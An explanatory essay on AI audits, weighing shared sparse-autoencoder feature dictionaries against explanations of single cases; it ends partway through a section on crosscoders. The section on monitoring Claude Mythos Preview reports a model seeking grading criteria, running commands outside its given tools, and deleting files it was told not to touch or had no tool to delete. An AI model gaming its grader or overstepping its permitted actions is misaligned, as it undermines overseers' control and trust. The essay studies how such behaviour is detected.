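# Should AI audits rely on a shared concept vocabulary or on explanations of single cases?

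## What auditors ask, and two ways of explaining a model

An AI audit examines an AI system, or the company that builds it, against stated claims or requirements. A typical way to audit the model itself is to feed it inputs and study the outputs, as Diakopoulos notes in *Auditing AI Behavior* (2026). Researchers have also built tools for reading a model's internals, the numbers it computes between input and output. How an auditor should use those tools depends on the question the auditor is trying to answer.

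Two auditors may examine the same language model for different reasons. One has to say whether and how this year's version differs from last year's, and needs a way of describing the model that stays the same while the model changes. The other has to say why the model, running as an agent on a company's computers, deleted a customer database. She needs a true account of that one event, and it hardly matters to her whether the same terms would fit other events or models. Both are ordinary audit work. Diakopoulos writes that once a system is in use, auditors may examine it after a specific event, periodically or continuously.

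### What makes an examination an audit

*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2026) gives general guidance on audits against published standards, an organisation's own policies, and law. It defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process in which the auditor gathers objective evidence and judges how far it meets the audit criteria, the requirements used as the reference. Audit evidence must be relevant to those criteria and verifiable.

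A standards-based audit here means an examination against written criteria, and another auditor should be able to repeat it. One purpose of ISO's auditing principles is that auditors "working independently from one another" reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances, and the previous edition, ISO (2018), referred to "reliable and reproducible audit conclusions". ISO wrote this guidance for management systems, the policies and processes of an organisation, and allows other uses provided that the auditors have the right competence. Applying it to the inside of a neural network is a real extension, but the demand for repeatability carries over easily enough. If one auditor finds that some internal quantity rose by a fifth, a colleague with the same access should find the same rise.

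*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) divides audits of the most advanced models into verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which measures or characterises a system or the organisation behind it. Both require deep access to information that the company does not publish. The paper also warns that a one-time assessment can quickly go out of date, because companies keep changing their models and the products around them. An auditor who makes comparisons will therefore need this year's report to still be meaningful next year. An investigator's finding has a narrower use in a standards-based audit, for instance to meet a requirement that the company establish the causes of serious incidents.

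### Activations, features and dictionaries

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's *activation*. One can picture an activation of *d* numbers as a point in *d*-dimensional space, or as an arrow from the origin to that point.

Reading the numbers one at a time does not get an auditor far. Many of a model's individual units, its neurons, respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, give the likely reason: the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space. A *feature* is a direction in activation space which an analyst takes to stand for one concept. (Standards bodies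 often use the word differently, for a measurable property of an input, such as a loan applicant's income.)

The usual tool for finding features is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a learned list. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation *z* into a much longer list *h*:

h = σ(zE + b)

Here E is a table of learned weights, b a list of learned offsets, and σ a function that, in the simplest version, sets every negative result to zero. Each entry of *h* gives the strength of one feature, and most entries should be zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

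ẑ = hD + c

Each row of D is one feature, and c is another list of offsets. The rows of D together form the *dictionary*. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small:

L = ‖z − ẑ‖² + α‖h‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The right-hand term adds up the feature strengths and multiplies the total by a weight α, which penalises every use of a feature. Without that penalty, Shu and colleagues explain, the SAE could memorise its data and separate nothing. Someone has to choose α, since no value is correct. A large α gives short descriptions that lose information, while a small one gives accurate descriptions with too many features to read.

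Training produces directions without names, and analysts name them afterwards, for example by collecting the texts that activate a feature most strongly or by listing the words the feature makes the model more likely to output. One feature in the survey responds to a passage about modified starch, cooking pits and ovens, and promotes words such as "food", "consumer" and "products". An analyst could reasonably label it "food", "cooking" or "consumer goods". The choice would matter more once someone used the label in a report on a different model.

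To measure how much a dictionary captures, researchers often quote the *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU):

FVU = Σ‖z − ẑ‖² / Σ‖z − z̄‖²

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the total squared error over many activations, divided by their total squared distance from their average z̄. The fraction of variance explained is one minus the FVU. The SAE in *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026), for example, has 32,768 features and uses 32 of them for each input. Its FVU is between 0.132 and 0.145 on the four language models that supplied its training data, and 0.106 on a fifth, so it explains roughly 86 to 89 percent of the variance.

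The 86 percent is a share of variance, which depends on how large a pattern is and how often it turns up. A rare pattern that precedes a harmful action may add almost nothing to the total, so an auditor should not treat the figure as the share of what matters. Auditors can also put the rebuilt activations back into the model and measure how much worse its predictions become. This comes closer to measuring what the model uses, but it is also an average over many texts.

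### Terms of description and scope

A *shared vocabulary* is a fixed, named dictionary that auditors use to describe many inputs, versions or models. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), for example, uses sparse features as shared audit variables for a whole panel of models. A *per-case explanation* explains why a model gave one output on one input. It might be highlighted words in the prompt, a paragraph of prose, or a diagram of internal steps.

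The distinction between a shared vocabulary and explanations of single cases differs from the textbook one between global and local explanation, which concerns how many inputs an explanation covers. *ISO IEC DTS 6254*, ISO/IEC's draft technical specification on explainability, calls an explanation global if it describes how a model's predictions come about in general, and local if it describes how a single prediction did. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction but lets a local explanation cover a small neighbourhood around the input. Whether a vocabulary is shared depends instead on whether the auditor fixed its terms beforehand and whether anyone will use them again. A set of rules that summarises one model's overall behaviour is global, yet it may contain no term that fits another model, while a per-case explanation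 can consist entirely of shared features.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds explanations of this kind. The researchers gave an 18-layer model an invented name and the start of its acronym, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed it with "DAG". To explain that output, they drew an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which features influenced which others, and how strongly. Three main paths start at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each runs through features for producing the word's first letter in the right position, then to a feature for producing "DAG". The graph is specific to one prompt, but its features come from a dictionary that the researchers trained once and applied to every prompt (a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that reconstructs the output of part of each layer).

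So an investigator can describe one incident in terms that a colleague will recognise from another. But her explanation will have the same gaps as the dictionary. Where the features fail to reproduce the model's computation, the graph contains "error nodes", which influence later steps but have no explanation. The method also leaves out how the model chooses which earlier words to draw on. "National" appears to contribute very little in the acronym graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that its main influence was through this missing part.

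Going the other way, from single cases to a general description, is harder than it sounds. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) points out that one can average most local explanations into a global one, but an average only helps if the cases resemble each other. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) examined a well-studied task in which a model must complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The researchers traced a separate *circuit*, the subset of connections that carries out the behaviour, for every prompt that each of three models answered correctly. They found no single circuit for the task. The circuits changed systematically with the structure of the prompt and fell into clusters. Averaging such circuits across all prompts could produce a mechanism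 that the model never uses on any actual prompt.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

Suppose the investigator asks the agent why it deleted the database, and it replies that it thought the database was a test copy. This answer may have nothing to do with the computation that produced the deletion, even though it is coherent and fits the facts.

*Faithfulness* is how well an explanation matches what the model computed. *Plausibility* is how coherent and understandable the explanation appears to people. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes both from *utility*, which is whether the explanation helps someone reach their goal. Sun warns that an unfaithful explanation can give users unjustified confidence in an output. This risk is greatest when the model explains itself. According to *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024),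 the way developers train language models makes the models' self-explanations "plausible by default".

ISO/IEC draws nearly the same distinction between a rationale, which identifies causes that affected a decision, and a justification, which gives sufficient grounds for choosing it without assuming anything about what did affect it. An investigator who asks for a rationale but receives a justification learns what a reasonable agent might have been thinking, which doesn't help prevent the next deletion.

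*Stability* is how little an explanation changes when the auditor repeats the analysis with another seed (the number that fixes its random choices), another sample, or another defensible setting. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) describes a related problem, local explanations that differ for near-identical inputs. The problems are different because even a slight change in the input may change what the model computes, and a faithful explanation should then change too. When only the seed of the analysis changes, and the input and model stay the same, any difference in the explanation comes from the method.

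Stability alone proves little. A method that blamed the last word of every prompt would be perfectly stable and nearly always wrong.

The main check on faithfulness is an *intervention*. The auditor changes a feature, an activation or the input, lets the model run on, and sees whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. The PyPI page for *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool for drawing attribution graphs, describes this as setting features to arbitrary values and observing what happens to the output. This is a much stronger test than reproducing the original output. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct their simplified model so that it matches the real one exactly, but they stress that the two may still use different mechanisms. They therefore disturb features in both models and compare the responses. The results were generally consistent with their graphs in direction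 and kind, with some deviations.

A successful intervention shows that the feature affected this output in roughly the predicted way. The feature's label could still be wrong, and other causes could have contributed.

### One activation, two exact descriptions

A toy case shows why accuracy is not enough for comparison. Suppose the activation has only two numbers and is (3, 4) on some prompt. Ana's dictionary contains the features (1, 0), which she labels "medical topic", and (0, 1), which she labels "asks for a dose". Ben's contains one feature, (0.6, 0.8), which he labels "risky medical question". All three features have length one.

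Ana: (3, 4) = 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1)

Ben: (3, 4) = 5 × (0.6, 0.8)

Both descriptions are exact. Ana reports strengths of 3 and 4 for two concepts, and Ben reports a strength of 5 for a concept not on her list. Someone with only the labels and numbers could not tell that Ana and Ben had examined the same activation.

The SAE loss does not settle whether Ana or Ben is right, because which dictionary has the lower loss depends on how often the two concepts appear apart in the training text. On this activation, the sparsity term is lower for Ben, whose strengths add up to 5, than for Ana, whose strengths add up to 7. On a prompt with the activation (3, 0), Ana's description is again exact, but Ben's best description is 1.8 units of his feature, which misses 64 percent of the squared length.

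If the model changes so that the original prompt gives (4, 3) next year, Ana reports that "medical topic" rose from 3 to 4 and "asks for a dose" fell from 4 to 3. Ben reports a drop from 5 to 4.8, with about 8 percent of the squared length unexplained. The change looks much smaller in Ben's report than in Ana's.

Interventions do not decide between the two dictionaries either. Suppose the model refuses to answer whenever the second number exceeds 2. Ana sets "asks for a dose" to zero, the activation becomes (3, 0), and the refusal disappears. Ben sets "risky medical question" to zero, the activation becomes (0, 0), and the refusal also disappears, so each has confirmed a prediction. Ana can also show that removing "medical topic" leaves the refusal in place, a test Ben cannot run with his dictionary.

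If Ben published his direction along with his label, Ana could do the multiplication and recover (3, 4). This works when both auditors are studying the same model. But the positions in the list have no common meaning across separately trained models, so the auditors would first need a way to match one space to the other.

Real dictionaries have the same problem on a larger scale. In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) call it non-identifiability, meaning that many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well, so an analyst cannot tell from the reconstruction error which of them is meaningful. The paper reports that, in practice, small changes in sparsity, dictionary size or the random starting point lead to very different decompositions.

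### Conditions for each choice

An auditor making comparisons needs more than a low reconstruction error. The features must recur in a second training run of the dictionary, or in the next version of the model, so that there is a common list to report against. The vocabulary must also cover what matters for the criterion in question. Gaps are easy to overlook because a new behaviour with no entry in the dictionary will look like no change. Finally, the features must keep their meanings. If "food" in last year's model responds mostly to supermarket advertising in this year's, a table that shows the same strength in both years is misleading, even if the auditor measured it carefully.

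The investigator can do without most of this. She may use terms that fit only one incident. But her account has to be faithful, meaning that it should predict the results of interventions she has not yet tried, and it has to hold when someone repeats the analysis with another seed or another reasonable setting. If she writes it in shared features, her colleagues can compare it with other incidents, but she then also depends on the dictionary having an entry for whatever went wrong.

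## Do features recur when the same dictionary is retrained?

The simplest test of a shared vocabulary is to train the SAE twice on the same model's activations, changing only the random seed, and compare the two lists of features. If a feature appears in only one list, an auditor has reason to doubt that it belongs to the model.

If she trained a dictionary once, published it and never retrained it, her reports would at least be consistent with one another. But she wouldn't know whether an entry describes the model or an accident of the dictionary's training, and she may have to retrain the dictionary once the model changes. Part of any difference she then finds could come from the retraining rather than the change in the model.

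### Matching two lists of directions

Features have no natural order, so feature 12 in one dictionary need not correspond to feature 12 in another. Researchers instead compare features by the *cosine* of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when two features point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Most of the studies below count a cosine of 0.7 or more as a match, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees.

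A threshold of 0.7 is lenient in two dimensions, where Ana's "asks for a dose" (0, 1) and Ben's "risky medical question" (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.8 and would match. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and unrelated directions in such spaces are almost always close to perpendicular. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) gives about 0.035 as the expected absolute cosine of two random directions in 512 dimensions. A cosine of 0.7 is therefore very unlikely to be a coincidence, though the two features can still differ.

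*One-to-one matching* pairs each feature with a different feature in the other dictionary, choosing the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing efficiently. If each feature were simply paired with its nearest neighbour, several features could share the same partner.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran this matching once on the decoder directions, which determine what a feature adds to the rebuilt activation, and once on the encoder directions, which determine when it becomes active. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

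The two SAEs for Pythia 160M, a small open language model, had 32,768 features each and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only 42 percent of their features were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, 30 percent were shared. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 percent of a typical dictionary's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

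Some of these orphans had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while the partner the algorithm assigned it responded to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

In the same experiments, overlap fell with dictionary size and rose with longer training. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of training data and compared each resulting dictionary with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on the model Gemma 2 2B, 2 percent of features matched strictly after 5 million tokens and 29 percent after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference in both cases. An auditor can therefore infer almost nothing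 from a good reconstruction score about whether the features would recur. For this reason, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, advises reporting feature stability alongside reconstruction loss.

### The probability that a feature comes back

With only two runs, one can't tell a feature that nearly always recurs from one that recurred by chance. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the activations at layer 7 of GPT-2, a small, older language model. Each SAE had 16,384 features, and only the initial weights differed between runs. These were *TopK* SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each token (64 in this study) instead of penalizing feature strengths.

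The researchers chose one SAE as the anchor and looked for each of its features in the other 95:

p̂ᵢ = (number of other SAEs containing a match for feature *i*) / 95

A feature has a match in another SAE if its decoder cosine with any feature there is at least 0.7. A feature with matches in 76 of the 95 other SAEs has an estimated *reappearance probability* of 0.8. The average was about 0.75, so one would expect to find about three quarters of the anchor's features in one more run.

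This is much higher than 30 or 42 percent. The choice between nearest neighbours and one-to-one matching doesn't explain the gap, since Gerasimov and colleagues tried both and got nearly identical sets of matched features. But their dictionary was smaller than either of Paulo and Belrose's and came from a different model, and they did not require the encoder directions to agree.

Individual features varied widely around the average. About 52 percent were stable, with at least a 0.95 probability of reappearing, and about 10 percent were unstable, with a probability of 0.05 or less. The other 38 percent fell in between. Training on ten times as much text (10 billion tokens) still left about 8 percent unstable. In other TopK dictionaries for GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma 2, the stable share ranged from 32 to 68 percent, so an auditor cannot assume that the 52 percent found for GPT-2 applies to her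 own model.

The unstable features were active less often, on an average of 0.18 percent of tokens, against 0.44 percent for the stable ones. They tended to respond to how a word is spelled, for example whether it starts with "Tor" or contains "wr". Typical stable features responded to reflexive pronouns, or to expressions of purpose such as "so as to". The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of the automatic explanations of unstable features and 11 percent of those of stable ones. GPT-5 sorted features into the two groups from their explanations alone with 88 percent accuracy, on a balanced test of 100 features.

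To test whether the unstable features mattered, Gerasimov and colleagues deleted random groups of features from the SAE's description of each activation. They deleted four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features were less active. They then measured how much the deletions worsened the reconstruction, and how much they worsened GPT-2's next-token predictions when it used that reconstruction. Deleting unstable features did little harm by either measure, while deleting a quarter as many stable features did much more.

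This is encouraging for describing a model's ordinary behaviour but less so for a safety audit, because both measures are again averages over ordinary text, and a rare but dangerous pattern barely affects them.

In a further control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same kind of SAE on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Many of the resulting features still received automatic explanations that scored well, but hardly any features recurred when the SAE was retrained, so retraining revealed a failure that plausible labels would have hidden.

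### Different features in the same subspace

When a feature fails to return, the second SAE may have missed something, or it may have represented the same part of the activation with different features. The GPT-2 experiment suggests mostly the latter. The researchers found the *subspace* that best contains the unstable features of one SAE, meaning the set of all points reachable by adding those directions in any proportions. That subspace accounted for the unstable features of other SAEs nearly as well as for those of the first.

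They reproduced the effect with artificial data whose true features they knew. Eighty features pointed in general directions in a 32-dimensional space, and another twenty all lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the eighty almost perfectly. The features in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25, although the plane itself reappeared more reliably than chance would predict. Twenty directions in two dimensions can replace one another in many combinations, and SAEs with different seeds learned different combinations.

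An auditor might therefore report how much of an activation lies in a shared subspace instead of reporting individual features. In GPT-2 this measurement would be very coarse, because the unstable features fill about 59 to 65 percent of the 768 dimensions (some 450 to 500) by the paper's measure of effective dimension. A region that large may be reproducible, but it is too large to name usefully.

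### The fifty most important features

Auditors are more likely to rank a dictionary's features by importance and read from the top than to look at random features, and the most important features recur less often. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, set one feature at a time to zero in the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model's next-token predictions became. In five models (GPT-2, Qwen 2.5 7B and three sizes of Pythia), the 50 features whose removal did the most damage recurred at rates of only 5 to 11 percent, compared with 47 to 63 percent for the whole dictionary.

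They trace this to *massive activations*, extremely large values that appear in a few positions of the activation and on a few tokens. Because of them, a single direction can carry up to 99.9 percent of the variance. A TopK SAE has to rebuild this direction but can do so in infinitely many ways.

Suppose the large value lies along the first of three dimensions, and the activation is (6, 0, 0). Two runs might describe it as follows:

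Run A: 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 5 × (0.6, −0.8, 0) = (6, 0, 0)

Run B: 5 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) + 5 × (0.6, 0, −0.8) = (6, 0, 0)

Both reconstructions are exact, but every feature in run A has a cosine of 0.36 with every feature in run B, so no features match. Deleting the first feature of run A leaves (3, −4, 0), which has a large value in the second dimension, where the activation was zero, because the two features no longer cancel. The deletion therefore does great damage, and the feature looks important even if it stands for no concept that the model uses.

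Delisle and Tan tested this by deleting only the sideways part of each top feature, the part that should cancel. In four models, this alone reproduced 88 to 100 percent of the damage. The result also depends on testing features by deletion. When they instead replaced a GPT-2 feature's nonzero values with others typical of that feature, also nonzero, 83 percent of the top 50 recurred. But in Pythia 1.4B, the same change raised the figure only to 27.5 percent.

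The two studies mostly do not conflict. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted large random groups of features, which measures what typical stable and unstable features contribute. Delisle and Tan deleted features one at a time and looked at those ranked most important. Over the whole dictionary, they too found a weak positive relation between importance and recurrence, with rank correlations between 0.11 and 0.19. Most of the unstable features can be unimportant even if a few dozen of them dominate the list that an auditor reads.

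An existing dictionary can easily be corrected by leaving out the features that align even slightly with the dominant direction, which are between 0.7 and 4 percent of the active ones. This raised recurrence among the new top 50 features to between 77.5 and 96 percent. A more thorough correction removes the dominant direction before training and adds it back afterwards. Neither correction much improved recurrence across the whole dictionary, which stayed between 44 and 68 percent. The two Gemma 2 models in the study needed little correction, because 87 and 92 percent of their top features already recurred without it.

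### Whether a match does the same work

So far, a match has meant that two features point in similar directions. They may still become active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that turn images into activations. Li deleted a feature's contribution, separately deleted the contribution of its match from another seed, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output:

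output error = Σ‖change from match − change from original‖² / Σ‖change from original‖²

A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25, so a match that had the right effect at half the right size would barely pass.

In three settings, 12, 41 and 70 percent of the 2,560 matched pairs passed. Almost no pairs passed in the controls, which included SAEs with random directions and deliberately scrambled matches, so the successes weren't due to chance. But even among pairs with encoder and decoder cosines both above 0.7, only 59, 79 and 89 percent passed, so counting matches by direction alone would overstate how many features do the same job.

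Li also gives a formula for the disagreement at the layer where the features sit, before the rest of the model runs:

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here *c* is the decoder cosine, ρ measures how far the two features are active in the same places and proportions, and *r* is the ratio of their overall strengths. For given *c* and ρ, the error is smallest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − (cρ)². It can therefore be below 0.25 only if cρ is above about 0.87. If two features have a decoder cosine of 0.7, their error is at least 0.51, even if they are active in exactly the same places. By this standard, the usual threshold is too loose for an auditor who wants to repeat an intervention.

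The layer error predicted the outcome of the full test for all but 23 to 34 pairs in each setting, and in one setting it took about a hundredth of the computing time. One pair that wrongly passed the layer-error check still failed the full test on new images. It would be sensible to screen matches with the layer error and run the full test on those that a finding depends on. The experiment covered only vision models, so it did not measure how often matches pass in language models.

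### Ways to make features recur

The type of SAE makes a large difference. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several on the same GPT-2 layer, all with 16,384 features:

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Penalty on feature strengths | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Hierarchical TopK (several sparsity levels at once) | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
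| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The original design, which penalizes feature strengths, is the most reproducible but reconstructs the activations least well. The three-number example suggests why the penalty helps. Runs A and B both use a total strength of 10, but the single feature (1, 0, 0) needs only 6, so a penalty on strength pushes both runs towards the same answer. Delisle and Tan added a small penalty of this kind to TopK SAEs. This raised recurrence among GPT-2's top 50 features from 6.4 to 94.9 percent and changed sparsity and reconstruction error by less than 1 percent.

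Another option is to penalise large weights in the SAE. On Pythia 70M, Jedryszek and Crook found that this raised the share of strictly matched features from under 2 percent to about 35 percent. These percentages cover only features that survive training, and the penalty eliminates about nine in ten. In one setting 1,699 of 16,384 survived, so the number of matched features rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600, a real gain but much smaller than the seventeenfold rise in the percentage. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size, and that training a smaller SAE might do nearly as well.

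Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled features from many runs. They removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 features with the highest reappearance probability, and briefly trained an SAE that started from them. Its reconstruction was close to an ordinary SAE's, and far fewer of its features were unstable. This seems the most promising route to a published audit vocabulary, because one group can do the extra runs once and everyone else can use the result. The selection favours common features over rare ones, so an auditor looking for rare behaviour should also keep the features that were left out.

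Benchmarks are an unreliable guide to which remedy reduces quality least. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained four similar SAE variants from three seeds each. On several standard measures, a different variant scored best with each seed.

### Should consistency come first?

In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should treat recurrence as an essential test of any dictionary. If features don't recur, others can't replicate findings about them, and analysts must relabel the whole dictionary after each run. They accept one-off features for exploration, but want measured stability behind any claim about causes or safety.

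They propose a single score, the average cosine under the best one-to-one matching of two dictionaries with *n* features each:

score = (1/n) × max Σ |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)|

TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M reached an average cosine of 0.80 between matched features, which the paper offers as proof that consistency is attainable. This does not mean that 80 percent of features recurred, and the researchers chose the training settings that gave the highest score. The rarest features averaged 0.51 and the most common 0.96. Matched features with higher cosines also had more similar explanations. When a language model rated that similarity out of 10, pairs with cosines above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and those between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1.

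Some mathematical results support the case for consistency. If every activation is a sum of a few features from a fixed list, and no two such sums are equal, then with suitable data any two TopK SAEs that reconstruct the activations perfectly must learn the same list, up to order and scale. Ghosh and colleagues prove that features converge as the amount of data grows, but they must similarly assume that all the best dictionaries contain the same features.

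In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) dispute that assumption. In Llama 3.1 8B, concepts such as temperature, colour and the days of the week lie along curves and surfaces, and moving an activation along them changes the output smoothly. An SAE has to cover a curve with straight directions, so one training run might divide temperature into cold, mild and hot, while another might put the boundaries elsewhere. They call these "different but equally valid decompositions" and recommend searching for groups of features that together cover a concept.

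Song and colleagues' own experiment lends this some support. They trained SAEs with room for 160 features on artificial data that had only 80. Each dictionary matched the true features well, with a score of 0.95, but two dictionaries matched each other at only 0.77. Disagreement between runs therefore doesn't prove that either is wrong. Bhalla and colleagues show that curved concepts can cause instability, but they don't measure how much of the instability in real models comes from them, and this is still unknown.

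The dispute matters less for an audit than it might seem, because two auditors using different dictionaries will produce different reports even if both dictionaries are valid, and a standards-based audit needs those reports to agree. An auditor can largely solve this problem by naming the exact dictionary she used and giving the reappearance probability of every feature her finding rests on. Where that probability is low, she can test whether a group of features recurs instead, or present the feature as evidence about that dictionary only.

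## Tracking one model through training and updates

Retraining a dictionary can change an auditor's report even if the model stays the same. To follow a model as it changes, she would rather keep the dictionary fixed. Any rise in a feature must then come from the model or the text it is processing, and she has to work out which.

### Monitoring Claude Mythos Preview during training

The AI company Anthropic worked this way while training Claude Mythos Preview, a language model it shared only with selected partners because of the model's hacking skills. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes how the company monitored reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and receives higher rewards for attempts that score better. At this stage, models can learn *reward hacking*, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task properly.

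Anthropic trained an SAE on one snapshot of the model from post-training, which follows the initial training on large amounts of text. The SAE covered one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. The researchers listed concepts to watch for, including reward hacking, deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and awareness of being tested. An automated pipeline built pairs of contrasting examples, which the researchers used to find features that matched these concepts. They also added features that had stood out when they investigated individual transcripts.

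At intervals during post-training, the researchers sampled transcripts and recorded each chosen feature's highest value in each transcript. They flagged a transcript if this value was in the 99th percentile of a reference set. A pipeline built on Claude grouped the flagged transcripts, and the researchers discarded groups in which the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a deceitful character. They read the most concerning remaining groups themselves.

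The filtering is essential because each feature's threshold is set so that about 1 percent of ordinary transcripts exceed it. If an auditor followed 20 unrelated features, about 18 percent of ordinary transcripts would exceed at least one threshold (1 − 0.99²⁰). The auditor therefore needs to read a flagged transcript before treating it as a finding.

Anthropic gives three examples of what the monitoring found. A "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for grading criteria. Features for snooping and security bypass were active while it ran commands outside the tools it had been given. A "guilt and shame" feature was active while it emptied files that it had no tool to delete. The deletion tool was missing because of a bug in the training scenario, but Anthropic still worried that rewarding the episode could teach the model to ignore implied restrictions.

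Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the monitoring revealed, but never used the features directly as a training signal. This matters because a model rewarded for keeping a feature inactive might learn to produce the behavior associated with that feature without activating it.

These examples show that the method can find episodes worth reading, but they don't measure drift. To measure drift, an auditor would need the share of transcripts at each stage in which a feature exceeds a fixed threshold. If that share rose from 1 to 3 percent, she would still have to rule out a change in the tasks or in transcript length, since a longer transcript gives a feature more chances to reach a high value.

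### What a dictionary from one snapshot can miss

Suppose a dictionary contains only the features (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and a prompt produces the activation (3, 4, 0). After an update, the same prompt produces (3, 4, 5). The auditor reports strengths of 3 and 4 both times, so her table shows no change, although it omits half of the new activation's squared length. She would notice the change if she also tracked the reconstruction error for each version, unless the new pattern were rare.

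Anthropic may have run into such a gap. In one training transcript, the model deleted a test file it had instructions not to modify. The researchers used a second tool, an activation verbalizer, which turns activations into short texts. These texts referred to a grader on about 10 percent of the tokens, but the researchers found no SAE feature for awareness of being graded. They were inclined to trust the verbalizer and suspected that their SAE was too small to have learned the feature. If so, the problem was the dictionary's size rather than its age, but an auditor relying on it would miss the concept either way. The evidence is not conclusive, since verbalizers can invent details.

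A feature can also stay in the dictionary while its effect on the model changes. Anthropic cut off transcripts just before a misaligned action and had both the original pretrained model and the final model continue them. Cheating on tasks and overeager actions had increased most over post-training, while deception and destructive actions had decreased modestly. The researchers had difficulty tracing these changes to particular features. Features' causal effects often changed during post-training, and the researchers found no clear correlation between a feature's effect on behaviour and how much its activation had shifted. In some cases, searching the training data for key phrases from the behaviour worked better.

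In one experiment, amplifying a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made the model more likely to refuse than to carry out the unsafe action. An auditor who sees such a feature become more active between two versions can't tell from that alone whether the model has become more reckless or more cautious.

### Training one dictionary on two versions

One way to avoid relying on an outdated dictionary is to train a new one on both versions of the model at once. Lindsey and colleagues introduced this kind of dictionary, called a *crosscoder*, in 2024. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used one to compare the small open model Gemma 2 2B before and after its training as a chat assistant. Comparing a model's internals before and after further training is called *model diffing*.

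The analyst runs both versions on the same text and records their activations at the same layer, z(old) and z(new). One encoder reads both activations and computes a single strength for each feature *j*:

fⱼ = max(0, eⱼ(old)·z(old) + eⱼ(new)·z(new) + bⱼ)

Here eⱼ(old) and eⱼ(new) are learned weights and bⱼ is a learned offset. Each version has its own decoder, so each feature has two directions, dⱼ(old) and dⱼ(new):

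ẑ(old) = Σ fⱼ dⱼ(old) + c(old)

ẑ(new) = Σ fⱼ dⱼ(new) + c(new)

Training reduces the reconstruction errors for both versions together. In the original design, it also penalises every use of a feature in proportion to the lengths of both directions:

penalty = μ × Σ fⱼ (‖dⱼ(old)‖ + ‖dⱼ(new)‖)

The weight μ works like α in the SAE loss. If a feature helps to rebuild only the new version's activations, the old version's decoder has no use for it, and its direction there should shrink towards zero. The analyst therefore compares the two lengths, or *norms*:

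norm score = ½ × (1 + (‖d(new)‖ − ‖d(old)‖) / larger of the two norms)

For example:

| Norm in old version | Norm in new version | Score | Reading |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.525 | Shared |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.75 | No clear label |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.975 | New |
| 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.025 | Only in the old version |

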